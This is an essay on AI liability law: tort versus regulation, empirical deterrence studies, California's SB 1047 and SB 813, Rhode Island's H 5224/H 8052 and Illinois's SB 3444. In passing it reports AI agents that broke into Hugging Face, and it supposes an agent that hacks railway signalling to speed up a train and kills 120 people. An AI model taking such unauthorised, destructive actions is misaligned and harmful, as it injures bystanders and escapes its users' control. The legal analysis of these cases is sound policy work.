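Another reason to favour regulation is that a company may escape being sued. Even patients who could easily identify the hospital that injured them rarely sue. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio and colleagues (1991) reviewed New York hospital records and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom only eight had filed claims. A mass poisoning would certainly bring lawsuits, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI to steal their bank password. Keith (2026) reports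 in *Panel* that, according to panellists, blame is also difficult to trace when several parties have modified an open model.

Whether lawsuits or regulation cost less to run depends on how often accidents happen, because a regulator costs money every year while courts cost little until someone is hurt. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006) found that lawyers, experts and other overheads cost 54 cents for every dollar that patients received. At that rate, the $400 million claim over the station poisoning would cost $216 million to resolve. An agency with 200 staff costing $300,000 each would spend $60 million a year, so lawsuits would be cheaper if such cases came up less than about once every three and a half years. Regulation would also impose compliance costs on developers, though there are only a few of them to inspect.

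Vox's *Can the courts save us from dangerous AI?* presented Weil's plan as attractive partly because it would not need large new government institutions, which AI companies might come to control. It noted that lobbying by AI-related companies rose 185% in 2023.

Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation. A regulator can't tailor its rules to every company, so it sets a general minimum, and liability gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to do more. He therefore thought that obeying the rules should not automatically protect a company from liability. For frontier AI, his test suggests relying mostly on lawsuits for a traceable accident costing a few hundred million dollars and mostly on regulation for one costing trillions.

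### The argument in Lawfare

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung reached a similar conclusion in May 2024. They saw tort law as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrived and to supplement it afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair, and a case can take years and then settle without producing a precedent. Regulation also applies to every developer, including one that wrongly believes its model is safe.

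They still wanted to keep lawsuits once regulators were in place. An industry can influence one agency more easily than courts in 50 states, and a jury can consider a precaution that regulators have not yet required. Damages also make it more expensive to break a safety rule, which helps when officials have trouble detecting violations.

Weil replied in August that liability should be the "centerpiece" of AI governance, with his proposed punitive damages dealing with the largest harms. He argued that a regulator has to estimate the risk, the cost of compliance and the benefit of the precaution to write a good rule, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Developers that expect to pay for harm would probably adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions even without a rule.

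That last point holds for accidents a developer can afford to pay for. For larger ones, it depends on whether juries would award the punitive damages Weil wants, which is doubtful given the Supreme Court's limits on such awards. Courts are slow, so Weil wants a legislature to write the liability rules in advance, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Both sides therefore want legislation, even though tort law already exists.

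Weil treats liability as the "centerpiece" but also accepts some regulation. Developers may be unable to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, so he would consider security rules and government help. He also thinks the indirect effects of open models may justify regulating them directly. In his example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI might then hurry and release something dangerous, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Liability also does little about developers moving abroad unless countries agree to enforce one another's judgments.

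Ramakrishnan's views have changed too. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2024, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he wrote that they were emerging, and that lawsuits and penalties could no longer be the main response. He cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

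### Whether companies respond to lawsuits

Weil and his critics all assume that the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do. Replying to a reader on Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the author (apparently Ball) calls that assumption "wishful thinking" and refers to a large empirical literature without naming any studies. That literature exists, but its results are mixed.

Researchers have studied the effect of liability most closely in medicine, because American states changed their malpractice rules at different times. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five states that had capped damages for pain and suffering with states that had not, and found that preventable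 injuries in hospitals rose by roughly 15% after the caps.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the effect of a rule that stops active-duty American soldiers from suing over treatment in military hospitals. Soldiers' families can sue, and so can soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity cut spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care that doctors gave for fear of lawsuits therefore seems to have had no benefit. But malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, and the premium often depends little on the doctor's own record. AI developers have almost no insurance for large accidents, so they might respond more strongly than doctors to the threat of lawsuits.

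Research on manufacturers supports both Weil's hopes and Ramakrishnan's fears. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that average liability costs raised companies' research spending relative to sales by 15%, but that very high costs reduced it. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) associated state laws that mostly limited liability with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. One explanation is that liability makes medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services more expensive, but comparisons between states can't easily confirm this because states that limit liability differ in other ways.

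The environmental studies are the most useful for AI because they involve companies that can avoid paying for the harm they cause. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares affected and unaffected subsidiaries and finds that the ruling raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, mainly because the companies invested less in pollution control. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers insure against damage they might otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. This is probably the best evidence for Weil's insurance requirement, although insurers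 can use a long history of claims to set prices for drilling, which they don't have for AI.

Some companies avoid liability by moving risky work into small firms that have too few assets to pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could likewise hand its riskiest tests to a contractor with few assets.

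None of these studies measures an event as rare as an AI catastrophe. They rely on large numbers of injuries, deaths or spills, and researchers can't compare catastrophe rates between groups of states when the rate so far is zero. If the effects did carry over, a reduction of 5% to 15% would lower a 0.2% chance of catastrophe to between 0.17% and 0.19%, which would be worth having but is much less than Weil hopes for. The effect could be larger, because a few executives make the decisions and far more money is at stake. It could also be smaller, because hospitals and oil companies learn from repeated claims, while a developer might never face one before the disaster. The evidence supports using liability for ordinary AI accidents but provides very little information about the largest ones.

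### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

Liability could do harm if, as Ramakrishnan worries, it leads developers to avoid looking for dangers. Plaintiffs could use a study showing that a model can help make a toxin as evidence that the model caused a poisoning and that its maker knew it might. Evidence of that knowledge can support punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have similar incentives, but regulators can require many of them to test products and report hazards. The public also depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their models can do.

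Suppose a strictly liable developer could pay $2 million to study whether its model has a particular flaw. There is a 10% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the study would find it. Repairing the flaw would cost $30 million, while leaving it unrepaired would create a 20% chance of $500 million in harm. The study and any repair cost $5 million on average and prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the developer ought to do the study. But if the developer never studies the flaw, victims may struggle to prove that the model caused their injuries.

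| Rule | Cost to the developer without the study | Cost to the developer with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, victims prove their case 40% of the time | $4 million | $5 million |
| Same, with double damages for failing to look | $8 million | $5 million |
| Double damages, victims prove their case 10% of the time | $2 million | $5 million |

In the first row the developer saves $1 million by not looking for the flaw. Double damages correct that in the second row, but not in the third, where they would have to exceed five times the harm. The example also favors looking by assuming that the repair removes the danger. If nobody knew how to repair the flaw, the developer would have to withdraw the model or keep a report that victims could use in court.

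Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that failed to look for a harm, disclose it or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators might be personally liable. A legislature could also penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer was using. These rules would make ignorance more expensive, but they take effect only after someone wins a lawsuit, and a developer's ignorance makes winning harder. He doubts they would be enough.

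In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues proposed other solutions, including requiring developers to investigate and document risks, treating the documents as evidence of care, and applying strict liability to some risks. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would be at most a partial solution. Evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering, and evidence that the model caused the harm would cost the company more than it does under negligence.

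A legislature could instead bar plaintiffs from using safety studies in court. Congress did something similar in 2005 for certain reports that hospitals make to patient-safety organisations. With such a rule, AI developers would have much less reason to avoid doing safety studies, but the families in the station case would lose some of their best evidence.

Disclosing mistakes may also cost developers less than they fear. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) examined a Michigan health system that began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation. Monthly new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.8. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. A hospital can also settle an ordinary mistake for a modest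 sum, which a developer could not do after a mass poisoning.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that developers can reduce both risk and cost by documenting their safety work, because voluntary standards already count as evidence of reasonable care. Documentation is most useful to developers whose records show that they followed the standards. Developers that suspect their records would show the opposite have the most to gain from not keeping them, and they are the ones outsiders most need to know about.

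Ramakrishnan also worries about what a developer would do after a very large accident. Suppose it has $20 billion and expects that in three years a court will order it to pay $50 billion. Careful work will not save the company, but a much more powerful model might earn enough to pay the judgment. Another accident would cost the owners only what they were already likely to lose. The company might therefore rush the new model out, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Requiring more insurance would make this less likely, and a regulator with power to stop training could prevent it.

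These arguments support a legal duty for developers to look for dangers, with officials or independent auditors checking that they have. Regulators need less expertise to enforce this duty than to enforce rules about how to build a safe model, because an inspector who does not know how to remove a model's ability to help with pathogens can still confirm that the company tested for it. Ball agrees with part of this. He and Ramakrishnan wrote in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a main task of frontier AI regulation is to help governments and the public understand the risks.

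### What a panel of experts preferred

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports on a RAND Delphi study that asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts answered questions over three rounds in January and February 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing the group's.

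The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. RAND's summary doesn't rank liability. If the experts assessed it as a separate category, it must have been among the six in the middle.

The experts were unsure whether most measures were desirable or feasible, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that don't need federal action, and mention disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

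The panel was small and met more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Experts may rate a useful measure poorly because they don't expect a legislature to pass it, so the panel's low opinion of mandatory audits isn't evidence that audits would fail to reduce risk. Its preference for incentives to disclose suggests that Ramakrishnan's worry is widely shared, or at least that the experts thought the shortage of information was important.

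### Certification in exchange for immunity

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from some lawsuits if they let outsiders inspect them. A government commission would license private certifying bodies, each of which would publish safety and security standards and audit the developers that choose to join. A certified developer couldn't be sued in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw the certificate of a developer that stopped meeting the standards. The commission would also check the certifiers and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

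The station poisoning shows what the public would give up. If the developer had a certificate, the families would have to prove gross negligence or worse, not just ordinary carelessness, and they might get nothing from the only defendant with money. A certificate would not protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because the company's agents broke in without any customer misusing them.

In return, outsiders would inspect the developer before any accident happened. Private certifiers could pay technical staff more than a government agency can, and update their standards without waiting for a legislature. A developer might also be more willing to study misuse risks if the results went to an auditor and ordinary negligence suits over misuse were no longer possible.

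Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that legal protection of this kind reduces a company's reason to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. Shavell raises the same problem in arguing against treating compliance as a complete defence. Ball's exception for gross negligence helps only in extreme cases. A certifier could keep raising its standards, but if certifiers compete for customers, a demanding one may lose business to a lenient one.

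An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious that conflict of interest can be. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly selected some factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Ball's commission could recheck certifiers' work, but developers would still choose their certifier unless the law also changed that.

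Immunity also leaves victims to bear their own losses. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls tort liability the stick, immunity in exchange for audits the carrot, and a no-fault fund the net. Such a fund pays injured people without anyone having to prove carelessness. A legislature could require certified developers to pay into one, so that victims' families would receive compensation without a trial.

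The offer also has to be worth accepting. If certification cost a developer $20 million a year and it expected to pay $5 million a year in damages for misuse, it would not join unless it wanted the certificate for other reasons, such as attracting customers. If it expected to pay $50 million, it would probably join, but so would other developers with large expected damages, including those with the most dangerous models. Senator Jerry McNerney's California bill, SB 813, contains a version of the idea. The bill's appeal to developers would depend on how much they feared losing in court without it.

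## Drafting a state bill: California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers and left victims' existing rights to sue untouched. Wiener, who represents San Francisco, had considered strict liability but rejected it. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 813, from the following year, would instead protect certified developers from some lawsuits.

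### How the text changed

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 and amended it repeatedly. The table compares three versions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood on 20 March, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version heard on 18 June. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the final text.

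| | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations in training, or similar performance | More than 10^26 calculations, costing over $100 million | Same as June |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure or from a model's own crimes; similar threats | Same, but mass casualties also count for attacks and crimes | Much the same as June, if the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm |
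| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Who could sue under the bill | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% for later violations | Same as March | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
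| Other money | Damages for people harmed | Damages for people harmed | Damages, and punitive damages under the existing state test |
| Strict liability | No | No | No |
| Compulsory insurance | No | No | No |

When Wiener wrote the bill, the largest models had used only about a tenth of the computation in the table. The June and final versions also covered some models made by fine-tuning existing ones and let state officials change the computation threshold starting in 2027.

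The March version required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. Business groups called this a catch-22 because a model can't be tested before it exists. The Senate committee replied that a developer that couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model if it adopted safeguards. The June amendments dropped the exemption for models that developers declared safe and required a written safety protocol for every covered model.

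### The clauses beside the proposals

The final standard was close to the one Ramakrishnan defends. A developer had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for the catastrophes it covered. The bill also banned the release of a model if such a risk remained, which dealt with a gap that Weil sees in negligence law. The ban didn't mention what the developer knew. Read literally, it could have applied to a company that tested thoroughly and still misjudged its model, although a court might well have required some fault.

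In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of its competitors, and how rigorously it investigated and documented risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, matching competitors would not have been a complete defence.

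The fourth consideration gave developers a reason to look for dangers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung made a similar proposal in May 2024, to treat safety documents as evidence of care. The bill went further by requiring developers to test their models, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Developers also had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it. That could have helped a company that, like Hugging Face, didn't know whose agents had broken in.

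SB 1047 did not include Weil's version of punitive damages. The attorney general could seek punitive damages only under the ordinary California test, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The closest equivalent to Weil's charge for a near miss was the civil penalty, which did not depend on a victim choosing to sue. It was available when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, even if nobody had been hurt.

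The penalty was small, however. For a first violation, a developer could pay at most 10% of the cost of the model's computation, which was $10 million if the computation cost $100 million and $100 million if it cost $1 billion. Unlike Weil's award, this cap would not grow with the chance of catastrophe.

The bill had no insurance requirement, so it dealt only with companies that made themselves judgment-proof on purpose. A court could make affiliated companies all pay if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would stop the state from collecting. That would reach a subsidiary that a developer set up to run its riskiest tests, but probably not an independent contractor with few assets. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers.

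The final text would have left several questions open in the hypothetical station poisoning. It didn't define "mass casualties", so lawyers could have argued about whether 40 deaths were enough. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which would have helped the developer if the poisoner could have found the same information on a public website. The attorney general would then have had to prove a violation. The March and June versions provided damages for the people harmed, but the final one listed "monetary damages" without specifying who would receive them. The families could still have brought their own negligence suit.

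### Sponsors, witnesses and the scholars

The California State Senate lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California as the bill's sponsors. In California, sponsors are groups that promote a bill and often help to draft it. KQED describes the Action Fund as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, the donor that also paid for Weil's research assistance. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose. Economic Security California belongs to a network that Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped to start and that campaigned mainly for guaranteed income.

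A shared donor doesn't show that the scholars influenced the bill, and little else in the public record connects them. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the main witnesses in favour at the June hearing were Revanur and Ari Kagan, a start-up founder representing Economic Security California. The head of a weather-forecasting company and Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce spoke against. Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR answered technical questions but took no position, and none of the five was a liability scholar.

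The Senate committee's list of 41 supporters includes many AI safety groups but not LawAI, GovAI or RAND. The committee's analysis quotes computer scientists, advocates and trade associations at length but does not quote any tort scholar. The only organisation on either side that works mainly on tort law was the Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill and campaigns to limit lawsuits.

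The dates also make it less likely that the papers led directly to the bill. Wiener told the hearing that he had published an outline in September 2023 to attract comments, four months before Weil posted his paper. Weil had been discussing liability with AI safety researchers that summer, so his ideas could have reached the drafters earlier, but the record doesn't show that they did. People did ask Wiener for strict liability. He said that people working in AI, whom he didn't name, had pressed him for tougher rules, and that he had turned down strict liability, licences and a private right of action, which would have let victims sue under the bill itself.

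### The amendments of August 2024

By August the bill had passed the Senate once and two Assembly committees, and the industry's opposition had grown. Wiener then made major changes, including removing the perjury penalty and changing the legal standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care. This lowered developers' risk of being sued for an honest failure, since a developer might take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that its model was safe.

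The final text also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, but kept a supervisory board. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model would count as its developer only if the computation cost more than $10 million. The attorney general could seek the large civil penalties only after a violation that caused harm or created an imminent threat.

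Anthropic had asked for many of these changes in a letter in July. It wanted the state to do less before an accident and rely more on deterrence afterwards, with courts considering the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. There is therefore better evidence that the clause closest to tort scholarship came from Anthropic, a company the bill would have regulated, than that it came from any of the scholars. Anthropic could reasonably expect its existing safety policies to do well under such a test, and it later told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported it.

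### The argument over liability

Opponents objected most to making developers liable for what other people did with a model. In a statement the Assembly committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who meant to do harm, because a developer can't foresee every use. It said the risk of liability would discourage developers from publishing model weights. The Chamber also thought the federal government should handle the whole subject, as CalChamber (2024) reported in April.

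The Assembly committee supplied some evidence for the worry about open weights. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model. Far less training can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million. A stranger could perhaps remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, and the original developer might be responsible for the result.

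The $10 million amendment seems to have worsened the drafting of this part of the bill, because the threshold also appeared in the definition of the modified copies for which the original developer was responsible. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a new covered model nor one of those modified copies. That would have excluded most copies with their safeguards removed, which was almost certainly unintended. If the station poisoner had used such a copy, the attorney general would have had to argue that the original model materially enabled the deaths.

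Start-ups were a weaker example. The weather forecaster told the hearing that an arsonist could use his company's predictions to choose a dry day, and that the forecaster himself would then be liable. He conceded that the bill didn't cover his current model, and its exclusion for public information would have covered a forecast that anyone could reasonably find elsewhere. His better point was that small companies build on large models and would suffer if a developer withdrew one. Wiener answered that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. Painter estimated that testing for dangerous capabilities took a few weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million, a small percentage of $100 million.

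The uncertainty about reasonable care was a more serious objection. Even the sympathetic Senate committee noted that reasonableness appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that developers might not know what it required. The four considerations in the final text helped, but they didn't set a minimum amount of testing. Common-law negligence has the same weakness, and a jury applying it would have had none of the bill's guidance.

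California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and Wiener told the hearing that someone could sue a developer over a misused model "today". Existing law covered models of every size and harms far below $500 million, and any victim could sue. His bill gave one official the power to sue over a few kinds of catastrophe, and he called this liability "dramatically narrower" than what developers already faced.

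That was true of the bill on its own, but developers would have faced both. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said it would not, and the final text preserved every existing duty and remedy. The bill might also have strengthened private suits by giving plaintiffs a safety statute to rely on. The poisoning victims could have pointed to a missing audit or an untested model, though they would still have had to show that the violation caused the deaths. So developers had some reason to doubt that the bill only repeated duties they already owed.

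Wiener also made the bill sound milder than it was. He told the committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. The June version already allowed suits over imminent threats, and a developer that did the evaluation could still break the law by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

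Governor Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises his view that it would miss small models in dangerous settings and burden large ones doing harmless work. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

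Governor Newsom did not give liability as a reason in his veto message. He may still have had it in mind. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, and the bill's opponents expected liability to cause that effect. But his stated objection would have applied equally to a bill with no damages clause, and in making it he did not reject the reasonable care standard or common-law negligence.

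Newsom then convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to develop what the California State Senate called "workable guardrails". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed in 2025.

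## State bills after the SB 1047 veto: wider liability and liability shields

Wiener left liability out of SB 53, but legislators in other states took it up. A Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable when a model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, while an Illinois bill would have excused them from liability for the largest disasters. Both bills stalled in committee. California's SB 813 also originally included a liability shield, but the legislature removed it before Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

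To compare the three, suppose a freight company asks an AI agent, which runs on a frontier developer's model, to speed up a late train. The agent breaks into the railway's signalling system to clear the line, and two passenger trains collide, killing 120 people. At $10 million a life, the harm comes to $1.2 billion. Nobody at the freight company wanted or expected a break-in.

### Rhode Island: judging the model as a person

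Representative Lauren Carson introduced House Bill 5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a companion bill. Gu said the legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", according to What's Up Newp (2025).

Under Rhode Island's bill *H 5224* (2025), the families would have to show that the model caused the deaths and that an adult who did the same thing would have committed a tort or a crime. They would also have to show that the freight company neither intended the break-in nor could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer would then owe the full $1.2 billion, however careful it had been.

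Crimes and intentional torts usually depend on what the wrongdoer meant to do, which is hard to establish for an AI model. Under the bill, if a person who took the same actions would have had the required state of mind, the jury presumes that the model had it too. The developer can offer evidence against the presumption but can't argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

The bill covers roughly the same models as SB 1047. It protects only people who were not using the model, and it excludes defamation. It also excludes deliberate misuse, so it would not help the families in the station poisoning, where the poisoner intended the deaths. It omits the other two parts of Weil's plan, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance.

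A developer could avoid liability by proving either of two defences. One is that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The other is that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", meaning the model did its job less well than the user expected but did nothing that would be a tort or crime in a person. An example is a model that misses a disease most doctors would also miss. Neither defence adds much, because a plaintiff who has proved that a person would have been liable has already disproved most of both.

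Weil supported the bill in written testimony to the House Judiciary Committee (*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil*, 2025). He argued that when a model misbehaves and its user is blameless, current law rightly would not make the user pay, but it will often let the developer off too, leaving the victim with nothing. He called the bill friendly to innovation because it imposes no requirements before harm occurs. He also argued that people who never used the model had not agreed to its risks.

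He told the committee that product liability would not fill the gap. It covers only commercial sellers, so he thought it would miss models that companies give away or provide as a service. Its rule closest to true strict liability covers manufacturing defects, which are rare in software because every copy is the same. Three months later Judge Conway let product claims proceed against Character.AI, which weakens his first point. The second still holds, because those claims concerned design, not manufacturing.

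### The gap in the 2025 text, and the 2026 version

H 5224's condition about what the user could have anticipated is a weak point. Since the Hugging Face break-in, any company that uses AI agents could arguably anticipate that one might break into a computer. The developer in the train accident could use that argument to escape strict liability, even if the freight company had no practical way to prevent the collision. As models misbehave in public more often, the bill would help their victims less.

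Carson introduced a new version in February 2026, and Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) fixes this problem while creating another.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training the largest models, and some who fine-tune them | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
| Who could sue | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
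| When the user's role defeats the claim | The user intended the conduct or could have anticipated it | The user intended it or caused it through negligence |
| Effect of the two defences | They defeat the new strict liability claim | They defeat every claim, including ordinary negligence |

The provision in the last row could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Suppose a model gives wrong drug doses about as often as competent doctors do, and its developer knows of a cheap fix but doesn't apply it. A patient could sue today, because a careful developer would have applied the fix. Under H 8052 the developer would have an "absolute defense", because the model met the human standard. Ramakrishnan's warning about comparing models with people applies more strongly here, because the comparison in H 5224 only limited a new claim.

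The 2026 bill is also loosely drafted. Its defences refer to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines, so the developer of a smaller model could not be sure that the defences applied to it.

Business groups opposed both versions. The Rhode Island Business Coalition sent a letter on behalf of 6,280 businesses (*H.5224, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2025). Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology trade association TechNet, objected that there is no established human standard of care for a general-purpose model and that developers could not predict their legal exposure under the bill. The bill does limit the comparison to a person doing the same job as the model, which works for driving a lorry or reading a scan, but less well for jobs that no person does, such as searching a million lines of code overnight.

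The House committee held H 5224 for further study on 11 February 2025, the date of Weil's testimony (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025). Rhode Island committees routinely do this after a first hearing, and many of the bills go no further. A Senate committee also held Gu's bill for further study in March (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025), and the House committee held H 8052 on 26 March 2026 (BillTrack50).

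### Illinois: a shield for the largest harms

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. Cutinello, covering a hearing on the bill for The Daily Line, called it an initiative of OpenAI. The company's support became widely known in April, when *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a report in Wired. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI had changed its approach from mostly fighting restrictive bills to promoting one that would protect it.

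The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model's test results, and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

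Under the bill, victims of the largest accidents would have to meet roughly the test for punitive damages just to get compensation, while victims of smaller accidents would only have to prove carelessness.

The conditions are easy to meet. The protocol has to summarise how the company tests its models, sets risk thresholds and protects its model weights, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. The developer must have followed the protocol before releasing the model, but the bill has no such condition after release, so a company that stopped monitoring misuse a month later might keep its protection. A developer that complied with a "substantially similar" law in another state, which might include SB 53, would also count as complying.

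A company could also meet SB 3444's conditions by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. Testing would provide some of the outside scrutiny that Ball's certification plan offers in exchange for immunity, but the bill makes the agreement optional. Ball would also limit immunity to other people's misuse, whereas SB 3444 covers cases where the model itself commits the crime.

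One argument for SB 3444 is that if a disaster will bankrupt a company anyway, greater liability changes little, while a published protocol does at least some good. But the shield starts at $1 billion, and Trout found in 2025 that even a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, so the bill would remove liability for many accidents where it still works. Congress also limited the nuclear industry's liability, but it made operators pay up to about $16 billion first. SB 3444 requires no insurance and creates no fund for victims.

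The threshold also produces a strange result, because a careless developer could owe less for a worse accident. Suppose the developer in the train accident had been careless but not reckless, and had met the bill's conditions. It could owe $600 million if the trains had been half empty and 60 people had died, with few others badly hurt, but it would owe nothing if 120 had died.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, told Wired that his group had polled people in Illinois and that 90% opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll is weaker evidence against the bill than it appears, because an opponent of the bill commissioned it and the question, as he described it, left out the bill's conditions and its limit to very large harms. Still, few people would probably have supported the exemption if the question had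 mentioned 100 deaths. Wisor also thought the bill had little chance of passing, given the state's record of regulating technology aggressively.

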